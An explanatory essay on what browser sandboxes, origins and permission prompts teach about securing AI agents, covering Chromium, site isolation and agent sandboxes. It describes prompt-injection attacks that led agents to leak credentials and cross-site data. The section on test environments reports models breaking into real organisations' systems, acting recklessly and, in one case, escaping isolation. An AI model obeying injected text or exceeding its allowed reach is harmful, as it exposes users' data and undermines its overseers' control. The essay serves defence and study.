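# What browser permissions and sandboxes teach about giving tools to AI agents

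## Browsers, AI agents and the problem they share

A web browser is a program that fetches documents from other people's computers and displays them. Most of these documents contain code, usually JavaScript, which the browser runs on the user's machine moments after the user clicks a link. The user has never vetted the code and seldom knows who wrote it. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to work towards a user's goal, with little supervision of each step. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a file, a web page, an email account or a shell (a command line for running other programs).

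Browser makers have spent about thirty years working out what code from strangers should be allowed to do, when to ask the user for permission, and how to contain any damage. Agent makers now face much the same questions, because an agent reads text from strangers while it has access to the user's files and accounts.

### What happens when a page loads

Suppose someone follows a link to a recipe site. The browser requests the page from the site's server, receives a file of text and markup, and runs the page's scripts. Some scripts are in the file itself. For others, the file gives only an address, often on another company's server, and the browser fetches the script from there. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the relevant internet standard, states that the fetched script runs with all the privileges of the page that named it. A visit to one site can therefore run code from several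 companies the user has never heard of.

A program installed on a desktop computer can usually do anything the person running it can do. It can open their documents, copy their saved passwords, upload their photographs and delete the originals. If code in a web page had those powers, following a link would be as risky as installing software from whoever wrote the page. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, aims to prevent this. According to its *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020), people need to be able to expect that "merely visiting any given link" will not affect the security of their computer or any essential part of their privacy. Someone can then order a meal on a restaurant's web page and avoid the greater risk of installing its app.

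Browser makers pursue the goal partly with a *sandbox*, an enforced limit on what a program can reach, even if an attacker takes it over. For example, a malicious image on a web page might exploit a bug in the code that decodes images. In Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, that code runs in a process that cannot open the user's files, so an attacker who controls the process still cannot read them.

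A sandbox around the whole browser would not keep one site away from another, so the browser also needs a way to tell sites apart. It uses the *origin*, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Two articles on a newspaper's encrypted https site share an origin. The unencrypted version of the site has a different origin because its scheme is http, and the newspaper's shop has a different one if it has its own host name. Under the *same-origin policy*, code from one origin may not read another origin's data, so a script on the recipe site cannot read the webmail in the next tab, even though the browser is logged in to both. But as Barth notes, a page may display images from other origins, run their scripts and send them information.

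A *capability* is a power that a platform can give to code or to an agent, such as reading the user's location, writing files or sending messages. (Older technical writing uses the word more narrowly. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to access an object.) A *permission prompt* is a dialogue that asks the user to allow or refuse a capability or an action, as when a map site requests the user's location.

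*Least privilege* is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for customers who give their names, but cannot print the passenger list. The restriction does not hinder the agent's ordinary work, and it limits the harm from a mistake or a bribe.

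### Reach, exposure and permission

People who discuss browser security often conflate three questions, which can be illustrated by a web page that uses the camera. The sandbox determines whether the page's code can reach the camera directly, and the operating system enforces it whatever the user clicks. *Exposure* is whether the browser offers pages any way to use a camera, which browser makers and standards bodies decide for everyone. *Permission* is whether this user has allowed this site to use the camera.

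W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a draft standard, separates exposure from permission by checking exposure first. When a page requests a capability of this kind, the browser checks whether the page arrived securely (roughly, over an encrypted connection) and whether the rules for that document allow the feature. If either check fails, the browser returns "denied" without showing the user a dialogue. If both pass, it looks up the user's decision, which is granted, denied or prompt. "Prompt" is the usual starting value and amounts to a refusal until the user answers. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the same arrangement, which they called fail-safe defaults. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system tends to lock someone out, which people notice quickly.

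A *grant* is a recorded decision to allow something. By default it belongs to an origin, so a grant to the map site doesn't apply to the recipe site. Whalley's draft text for a European browser standard makes that default a requirement. A grant may expire when the page closes, after a fixed period, or never.

A platform can expose a capability to websites without asking the user for permission. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* found that Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on qualifying desktop computers, and that any HTTPS site can then run the model without a consent prompt. A tighter sandbox would not change this, because the sites are using an interface that the browser maker built for them.

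### How an agent works

The program around the model does most of the routine work in an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the current folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to display a file. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

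Agents that operate a browser follow the same pattern. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the program captures the current tab as a screenshot or page structure, the model picks an action such as clicking, scrolling or opening a new address, and the program performs it and captures the tab again. The agent works inside the user's logged-in sessions, so websites treat its clicks as the user's own.

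The questions of reach, exposure and permission also apply to agents, and products handle them unevenly. The sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, though a user who reads that Codex has a sandbox could easily assume it covers more. Bolin states that tools from outside suppliers, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to provide their own safeguards. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for such actions. Using a remote machine keeps the agent away from files on the user's laptop but doesn't protect a mailbox that the agent can open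 from anywhere.

### Prompt injection

The program appends every tool result to the prompt, so strangers' words end up in the same text as the user's request. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In a mild example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an agent looking for a flat recommends a poor one because it follows hidden instructions in the listing.

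Programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. They stop it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the parts of a prompt and training models to give some parts more weight, but he thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate the attacks. He advises assuming that the model can be fooled and putting fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do afterwards.

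Browser makers never found a way to keep all hostile code out, and much of their security work has gone into limiting what that code can do once it runs.

### One request, step by step

A user types: "Find the invoice in my mail and pay it." An agent might proceed like this.

| Step | Power the agent needs | Strangers' text it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Read mail | Subject lines and previews from anyone who knows the address |
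| Open the message and its attachment | Download and open a file | The covering message and the invoice, including text too faint for a person to see |
| Check the details on the supplier's site | Load web pages | The page and any adverts or reviews on it |
| Open the bank's site | Act in the user's logged-in session | Payment references that other people wrote |
| Make the payment | Move money | The payee, amount and account number on the invoice |

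The task needs one message and one payment of a set amount to one payee, but the agent usually gets access to the whole mailbox and the whole banking session. A list of permitted tools narrows this access less than it seems to, because a browser-using agent has a tool for clicking. Meng and colleagues point out that the agent can use the same click to read an email or delete one, depending on where it lands.

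The search alone can expose the agent to an attack. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an email that tries to make an agent forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. Such an email only has to contain the word "invoice" to appear in the search results.

The payment step is harder because an invoice is a stranger's instruction to pay, and the user wants the agent to follow it. David C quotes a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strictly applied, the rule would bar an agent that has read the supplier's email from touching the bank account, and the agent couldn't pay the bill. So a check outside the model has to authorize the payment, such as a fixed list of known payees or a review by the user. OpenAI reports that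 the ChatGPT agent pauses for confirmation before a purchase, which helps if the user compares the account number with one from an earlier bill. OpenAI's "logged-out mode", in which the agent starts without access to the user's accounts, is good protection for holiday research, but paying a bill requires that access.

### Timeline, 1995 to 2026

- 1995: Browsers begin to keep sites from reading each other's data, by the dating in Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).
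- 2008: Google releases Chrome, which runs its page-rendering code in a sandbox.
- December 2011: Barth's standard sets down a common definition of an origin.
- 2018: Chrome for desktop computers adopts site isolation, which runs each website in its own operating-system process.
- December 2020: Adobe ends support for Flash, once the most common browser plug-in.
- 2022: The term "prompt injection" enters use.
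- April 2025: OpenAI launches the command-line version of Codex.
- October 2025: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Security researchers soon manipulate the agent with a few words hidden in a document.
- December 2025: OpenAI concedes that some attacks of this kind are likely to persist, as Fortune (2025) reports.
- January and February 2026: University of Washington researchers test seven agentic browsers. In four of them, injected text on one page can make the agent read another site's data. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, brings the four-in-seven result to a wider public in July.
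- June and July 2026: Press reports that Michael and Roesner cite describe hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, and Claude, Anthropic's model, breaking into three organisations during tests.
- September 2026: Malicious extensions, the add-on programs that users install in a browser, can manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*.

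### What the evidence can support

Telemetry, the usage data that companies collect from their own products, is the best guide to what people do in daily life, such as how often they approve a permission prompt. But it does not show whether a person who clicked "Allow" understood the request, and companies choose which figures to publish. A controlled study can show that one dialogue design causes better decisions than another, because the researchers change only the design, but participants often have nothing of their own at stake.

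Vulnerability counts need more careful interpretation. The number of bugs found in a browser depends on how many people are looking and how much a discovery pays, so the count can rise even as the software improves. The location of the bugs and what an attacker gains from each are usually more informative than the total. A single incident proves that a failure can happen, and is enough to refute a claim that a defence is complete, but it doesn't show how often failures happen.

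The record for agents is short and consists largely of demonstrations. The Washington result shows that an attack worked on four products in early 2026, but not how many users have suffered one. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale, but that statement is now a year old and rests on the company's interpretation of its own data. Michael and Roesner could observe their five agents only from the user's side because the code is closed, and such products change from month to month.

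Benchmarks have a different weakness because they contain a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers adapt. Meng and colleagues report that CELLMATE, their prototype sandbox for browser agents, blocked the injection attacks in one such benchmark and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%. That result is some evidence that the sandbox works, but its design is stronger evidence. A fixed rule outside the model checks each request the browser sends to a website, so a reader can work out what the rule will stop without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

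## Sandboxes: limiting what running code can reach

In 2008 most browsers still ran as a single operating-system process, as NCSA Mosaic had in 1993. The code for decoding images, running scripts and saving downloads shared that process, which had all the privileges of the person using the computer.

An attacker needed only one bug to run code on a user's computer. Suppose an image decoder sets aside room for 1,000 bytes and never checks that the picture fits. A larger picture overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the processor run them as instructions, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. The attacker's code could then read the user's documents, record keystrokes or install a program that kept running after the browser closed. The user only had to view a page, and attracting visitors was cheap. Barth, Jackson and Reis,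 in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, put the cost of a domain and its security certificate at about $5, and mention an earlier study that drew a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

### Chromium's two parts

Barth and his co-authors worked on the design Google used for Chrome. They assumed an attacker already knew of an unfixed bug and could get the user to open a hostile page. Even then, they wanted to stop the attacker from installing lasting malware, logging keystrokes in other programs or reading files on the disk.

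Their answer was to split the browser in two. The *browser kernel* has the user's full privileges and deals with windows, storage and the network. The *rendering engine* turns web pages into pictures and runs inside a sandbox, with roughly one copy of the engine for each tab. A page passes between them like this:

1. The kernel fetches the page and hands it to the engine without interpreting the HTML.
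2. The engine parses the page, runs its scripts and draws the result as an image in memory.
3. The kernel copies that image into the browser window. The engine never controls the window itself.
4. When the user types, the operating system delivers the keystrokes to the kernel, which forwards them only if the page has the focus.

Chromium's sandbox supported Windows first, and it relies on Windows to enforce its limits. When a program tries to open a file, Windows checks the program's security token, a record of its identity and privileges. Chromium runs its rendering engine with a token that fails almost every such check. But many USB sticks used a file system with no access rules for Windows to check, so a hijacked engine could still read and write files on them.

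Web pages need some of what the sandbox blocks, so the engine sends requests to the kernel through a narrow interface, and the kernel checks each one. The kernel will fetch any ordinary web address, but it won't let most engines fetch addresses that point to the user's disk. It saves downloads only in a designated folder and rejects certain risky file names. It lets the engine upload a file only if the user has picked it.

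The engine also does most of the *parsing*, which turns raw bytes into a structure that a program can use. Parsers handle bytes that the attacker wrote, and they had a long history of security bugs, so the designers put most of this work in the less trusted half, where a bug would do the least damage. For example, the kernel downloads a website's icon, sends it to an engine for decoding and gets back a plain grid of pixels. The kernel still partly parses and decompresses network responses itself, because moving that work to the engine would have slowed the browser and complicated the code.

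### A year of other browsers' bugs

To estimate how much the split would help, Barth and colleagues reviewed the vulnerabilities fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. For each one, they worked out which part of Chromium would have contained the faulty code.

| | Rendering engine | Browser kernel | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
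| Those allowing arbitrary code execution | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The sandbox would have contained the 38 bugs in the second row, about 70% of the most dangerous kind. They could still have done harm, because the attacker would have controlled an engine and could have sent requests to the kernel.

Eight of the 11 dangerous kernel bugs arose because the browser passed badly checked input to the operating system. In one, it failed to clean up a web address before asking Windows to open it in another program. Putting more of the browser in a sandbox would not have helped, because some part of the browser still has to make that request.

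These figures are a forecast. The bugs came from other companies' code, and the people who classified them had designed the system being tested. The count is also rough, because a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. In their short public summary in *Security Architecture*, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) claim only that the numbers suggest sandboxing the engine "is likely to help".

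A bug in Chromium itself provided a more direct test. After building the sandbox, the team learned that the engine's software for reading XML, a common data format, would fetch any address named in a document and insert the contents into the page. They wrote an attack using this bug, and the kernel refused its request for a file on the user's disk but fetched the page it requested from another website.

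### Data held by websites

The kernel behaved as intended in both cases. Its designers had left several threats out of scope, including phishing, flaws in websites' own code and the theft of data held by websites. An attacker who took over an engine could get the cookies that keep the user logged in to every site, along with any passwords saved in the browser. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default.

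The designers accepted the risk to website data for the sake of compatibility. Pages routinely include images and style sheets from other sites, so the kernel could not block requests to other sites without breaking ordinary pages. It left the same-origin policy entirely to the engine, which was the part most likely to fall to an attacker. (Site isolation later addressed this weakness.)

In 2008 the choice protected much of what people valued, because their documents were on their own disks. Jia, Chua and colleagues (2016) argued in *"The Web/Local" Boundary Is Fuzzy* that services such as Dropbox and Google Drive had undermined this protection. These services keep a folder on the user's computer identical to a folder online. If an attacker's code can act as the user on the service's website, it can add a file to the online folder, and the syncing program will copy that file to the disk without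 the attacker having to break the sandbox. Jia and colleagues showed that, starting from known kinds of memory bugs in Chrome's engine, an attacker could place programs on the user's computer, install unwanted applications and misuse its sensors.

The sandbox still worked as designed, but it protected less of people's data as they moved their files online. The same limit applies to an agent that works in the user's mailbox or bank account.

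### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents suit sandboxes better because much of their work involves local files and commands. The difficulty is that the user wants the agent to change some of those files.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user to approve every write, shell command and network request. Users soon stopped paying close attention to these requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox, built with isolation tools available on macOS and Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and can write within the project folder, but have no network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. Most of the approvals had therefore concerned actions that a fixed boundary could handle, though the figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

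OpenAI's Codex has a similar default. It can read files almost anywhere on the machine, write within the project folder and use the internet only if the user allows it. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, separates the sandbox, which limits what commands can do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask before going further. The sandbox's limits also apply to any program that a command starts, such as a stranger's script launched by a project's tests.

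An agent needs limits on both files and the network. If Codex can read nearly every file on the machine, only the network block stops it from sending out a stolen password. With only a network block, a hijacked agent could add a line to a script that the user runs every morning outside the sandbox, and that script could send the data later. Even inside the project folder, Codex cannot write to a few subfolders such as .git, which can hold scripts that run automatically.

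An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed why these limits matter. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code what looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, filters for suspicious instructions had little to flag. Blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file would have prevented the leak, however the model interpreted the request.

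A network limit has to work even on programs that ignore the system's network settings. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that changed those settings so that common tools would try to connect through a dead address. This kept most programs that follow the settings off the internet, but any program could ignore them and open its own connection. OpenAI replaced the prototype with a version that runs commands under separate Windows user accounts, one of which the firewall blocks from the network. Installing this version requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

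Even an enforced limit usually needs openings. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine could reach only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic's service, using an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks that such requests carry the session's own credentials. It also concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. With the eight kernel bugs in the 2008 count, the damage also came through an opening the system needed.

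*Sandlock* (2026), which presents a prototype sandbox for agents, describes network access as "essential but dangerous", because agents need to download software and consult documentation. It proposes dividing a task into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access. This resembles Chromium's design, which also puts a stranger's content on the side that can do least. The approach suits a task such as installing packages and then running tests, but it suits the invoice example less well because the payment depends on details in the stranger's message.

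A sandbox also has no effect on tools that run outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that confines the tools it runs directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server. The same is true of Codex. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because some need to work with other programs on the user's computer.

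Anthropic's three main products show how the choice of sandbox changes what an agent can do:

| Product | Where its code runs | What a hijacked agent could damage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The contents of the container | No access to files on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, with operating-system limits | The project folder | The user must judge requests to go beyond the limits |
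| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares with it | Slower to start, and a company's security software cannot see inside |

The damage column assumes that the sandbox is on and that the user has connected no outside accounts.

### The browser as the agent's sandbox

Paul Kinlan, who works with web developers at Google, proposes using the browser to confine an agent. Willison, in *the browser is the sandbox*, quotes Kinlan's argument that browser makers have spent 30 years building a sandbox to run "incredibly hostile, untrusted code from anywhere on the web". Kinlan built a demonstration called Co-do to test whether a product like Cowork could run inside a web page.

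The idea has practical appeal because the sandbox is already on almost every computer and attackers have tested it for years. Anthropic's experience supports using such established parts. In its products, the standard isolation software held up, but the company's own network filter failed.

But a web page cannot start the other programs on a computer. A coding agent needs Git, Python, package managers and build tools, often in whatever version the user has installed. Wiesen rejected one of Windows' own sandboxes on similar grounds, because it suits applications that know in advance what they will need. Kinlan's approach is more promising for sorting documents or editing a spreadsheet than for general programming.

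The browser's sandbox also doesn't control what happens to a file once the user has shared it. An agent with permission to edit a folder can still ruin the files in it. If the agent relies on a model hosted elsewhere, it must also send that model any text the model needs to read. The page's developer can restrict which other addresses the page contacts, but the Cowork case showed that data may still leak through an approved address.

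### Test environments that were online

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its supposedly closed test environments had been connected to the internet. The company had been measuring its models' hacking skills on practice networks built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions for each exercise were to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They also stated, wrongly, that the model had no internet access. Models had used the connection to enter the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

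Neither company had noticed the three cases. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. All four cases involved environments from the same partner.

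These were configuration failures. No model had to get past a barrier to reach the internet, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. According to the company, the missing precautions were checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the runs as they happened and reviewing the logs more thoroughly. The first can be as simple as trying to open an outside web page from the test machine.

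The models' conduct still mattered. In July, Anthropic described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). By September, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The only barrier was a sentence in the prompt, which could not block a connection.

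Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which a routine connection test might well have missed. In the other incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better isolation would have changed the test by removing that access.

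### The cost of confinement

A sandbox that blocks necessary work gives people a reason to turn it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. Claude Code also has a setting that skips every permission check, which is much less trouble. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users there had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access.

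*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Twenty-six used a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never tried one. The 33 current and former users most often complained about getting networking to work (eight mentions), having to set up their tools again (eight) and sharing files with the sandbox (seven). Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and calls the results an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among other users.

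The survey provides only modest evidence that people abandon sandboxes in frustration. Far more respondents had never used one. Of those, 60% said they had never considered it, and about another quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. An easier sandbox might persuade the second group, but one that is on by default would probably serve the first group better.

Many products leave sandboxing to the user. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding, as of July 2026. Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and five of the agents had none built in. Codex, by contrast, applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode. OpenAI (2026) also requires its own staff to keep Codex in the sandbox, and individual employees cannot override this. Common network destinations are open, some are blocked,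 and unfamiliar ones need approval, so ordinary work can continue.

Chromium's designers treated compatibility as a requirement from the beginning. They passed over research browsers that separated websites more strictly because those designs broke existing pages. They also noted that running Firefox inside a virtual machine protected the user's files from attackers but prevented the user from attaching them to an email. Their own sandbox passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and Google delivered it to millions of people as part of the browser, with no setup required.

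## Origins: keeping one site's data from another

Chromium's 2008 sandbox did little to protect the email, bank balances and medical records that people keep on websites. For its first ten years, Chrome relied on the rendering engine to keep one site's data from another.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google moved the job of keeping sites' data separate to the operating system. Browser agents have since opened a route for data between sites, and the operating system does not control it.

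### Two ways into another site's memory

Before 2018, Chrome often ran pages from several sites in one process. A web page can contain a *frame*, an area that displays a separate page, often from another site. Chrome ran the framed page in the same process as the page around it. A hostile page could therefore frame a site where the user was logged in, and only the engine's own checks kept the attacker's code from reading the user's data.

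Reis and his co-authors, all at Google, considered two kinds of attacker. One has exploited a bug to take control of the rendering engine. This attacker can read all of the process's memory and can also lie to the rest of the browser, for example by posing as the user's bank to obtain the bank's cookies.

The other attacker needs no bug in the browser. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is clear that the program needs them. If the instructions turn out to be unnecessary, the processor discards their results, but they still leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can work out what those instructions read by timing how quickly memory responds. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers made public in January 2018, uses this effect. Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could use it to read anything in its own process, including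 data that the same-origin policy barred it from reading. Browser makers could not simply fix the flaw, because it comes from a feature that makes processors faster.

Browser makers first tried to make the attack harder. They gave web pages less precise clocks and withdrew a memory-sharing feature that could serve as a clock, which disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD. Attackers could still build clocks in other ways. Chrome's engineers also changed how the browser compiled JavaScript, but some of these changes slowed certain programs by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Site isolation assumes that a page may be able to read all the memory in its process, so it keeps other sites' data in separate processes.

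### One site, one process

Chrome now reserves each rendering process for a single site. A site is broader than an origin. It consists of the scheme and the registered domain name, so a newspaper's main pages and its shop at a subdomain count as one site. Google chose the larger unit because isolating every origin would have broken some pages that used an old feature to change their origin while running. Up to 13.4% of page loads used that feature.

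Frames required the most disruptive changes. A news article with an advert from another site now needs two processes, although the user sees one page. Each process draws its own part, and a separate process combines the pictures without giving either site access to the other's. Messages between the article and the advert go through the privileged browser process. The team had to rebuild the command that searches a page for a word, because the text might now be in several processes, and the search must not reveal to the advert's site whether the word appears in the article.

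Separate processes would not be enough, because a page may request images and scripts from any site. A hostile page could request the user's bank statement as an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the hostile page's memory. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the process, withholding other sites' HTML, XML and JSON (a common data format), which a page can't properly use as images or scripts.

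Many websites label their scripts as HTML by mistake, so before blocking a file, Chrome looks at the start of it to confirm the label. With this check, the filter blocks less than 1% of responses, instead of the 20% it would block if it relied on labels alone.

The browser process also records which site each rendering process belongs to, and it blocks requests from that process for another site's cookies, saved passwords or permission grants. An uncompromised rendering process doesn't make such requests, so Chrome can treat one as evidence of an attack and shut the process down.

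### The price, the limits and the timing

Site isolation took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. Google introduced it in stages, beginning with pages that involved browser extensions, which were about 1% of page loads.

In October 2018, Google compared Chrome users who had site isolation with users who did not. Site isolation increased Chrome's total memory use by 9% to 13% and delayed the first visible content by at most 2.25%. The number of rendering processes rose by about half, but each one was smaller. Loads from the back and forward buttons slowed the most, because these pages often come from the computer's own storage, which leaves little waiting time in which to start a process. For the faster quarter of those loads, the delay grew from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

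Google received nine reports of bugs that let a page bypass the same-origin policy in the six months before site isolation launched, and two in the six months after, both of which site isolation contained. These numbers are too small to prove much. Reis and colleagues also counted 94 such bugs reported between 2014 and 2018. Their more persuasive argument about these is that a bug in the engine's checks cannot expose another site's data if that data is not in the process.

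Site isolation has gaps. Subdomains of one site can still share a process. Images, videos and scripts from other sites still enter a page's process because pages need them, and 14 reported bugs let attackers steal images or media this way. The filter lets through files it cannot classify. Chrome also depends on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can cross that boundary. In 2019 Google had not yet brought site isolation to phones, where memory was scarcer.

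Google had begun the project years before Spectre became public, to contain bugs in the rendering engine. Much of the new design existed when Spectre was announced in January 2018, so Google could turn it on for desktop users by the middle of that year. A team that started after the announcement and worked at the same pace would have finished around 2023. The engineers had not predicted Spectre, but their boundary worked regardless of how an attacker came to read a process's memory. For makers of agents, a boundary that holds however the attack works is worth building early, because adding it to a finished product can take years.

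### An agent that reads every tab

Suppose a user has a bank page and a forum open and asks an agent to summarise both. Chrome keeps the two pages in separate processes. The agent's program copies the text of both pages from the browser into one prompt. The processes are still isolated, but the model's input now contains both the bank balance and a stranger's forum post, and any labels showing which site each came from are not enforced. If the post contains an instruction and the model follows it, the agent can type the balance into a reply on the forum.

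Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), they report that ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read frames from other sites. They conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. They completed a data theft only on Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers did not try to find an injection that would fool each model.

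The attack also works only if the victim's site lets other sites load it in a frame, which a careful bank can refuse. But it works in the opposite direction too, so a malicious advert in a frame could steal data from the page around it.

Some other products gave the model less. When the user clicked a button to summarise, Firefox sent the model the main page's text, with no sign that the page had frames. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not appear to receive frames either, but it freely read open tabs from different sites, which left another route between sites open.

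Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security firm published in January 2026, maps these routes more generally. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and whatever the agent has read
- the outside servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each of which is a zone of its own
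- the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages

Data can cross between an agent's chat and the websites it visits in four risky ways. Hostile text can enter the chat, and so can private data from a site where the user is logged in. In the other direction, the agent can send material from the chat to an outsider, or use it to change something in the user's browsing, such as which account is logged in.

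The worst attacks combined several crossings. Testers at Trail of Bits made agents send an attacker personal details from a site where the user was logged in. They also made an agent silently log the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. In another test, a direct message on Instagram led an agent to leak the names of contacts or parts of other messages. Both the hostile text and the private data were on Instagram, so keeping sites apart would not have separated them. The vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name the products, and outsiders cannot tell which have since been fixed.

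Brave, which makes a competing browser, had reported a related problem in Comet in 2025. According to Meng and colleagues' summary of the finding, Comet passed web page content to its model, and attackers could use this to take control of users' accounts.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data between sites, using imitation websites. Ten kinds held private data, such as a bank or a mailbox, and five kinds were places where an attacker might read what the agent wrote, such as Reddit or Google Forms. The agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page with planted instructions. Atlas copied the requested private data onto the second page in 99 of 150 runs. Only exact matches counted as leaks. Atlas ran only three times on each pair of sites, so the overall figure is more reliable than the figure for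 any one pair.

Removing the planted instructions stopped these leaks, but the team found another setup in which an agent leaked data without any attacker. They put a private page in a frame and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the whole page in a text box on the outer site. It copied private data into the box every time. The user had asked for a summary, and the agent had no rule for recognising that the frame belonged to someone else.

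### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google limits which sites an agent can use for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that an unrestricted agent could effectively bypass site isolation. Chrome cannot confine an agent to one site, since users want it to do things like read a recipe on one and buy the ingredients on another. The December 2025 design, Agent Origin Sets, keeps two lists for each session: *read-only origins*, which the agent may read, and *read-writable origins*, where it may also click and type.

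The design works as follows:

1. The model that plans the task proposes an origin.
2. A separate *gating function* judges whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. It does not see untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot address it directly.
3. If the function approves the origin, Chrome adds it to one of the lists. The browser withholds frames from unlisted origins, so their text never reaches the model.
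4. The agent can pass what it has read only to origins on the read-writable list.

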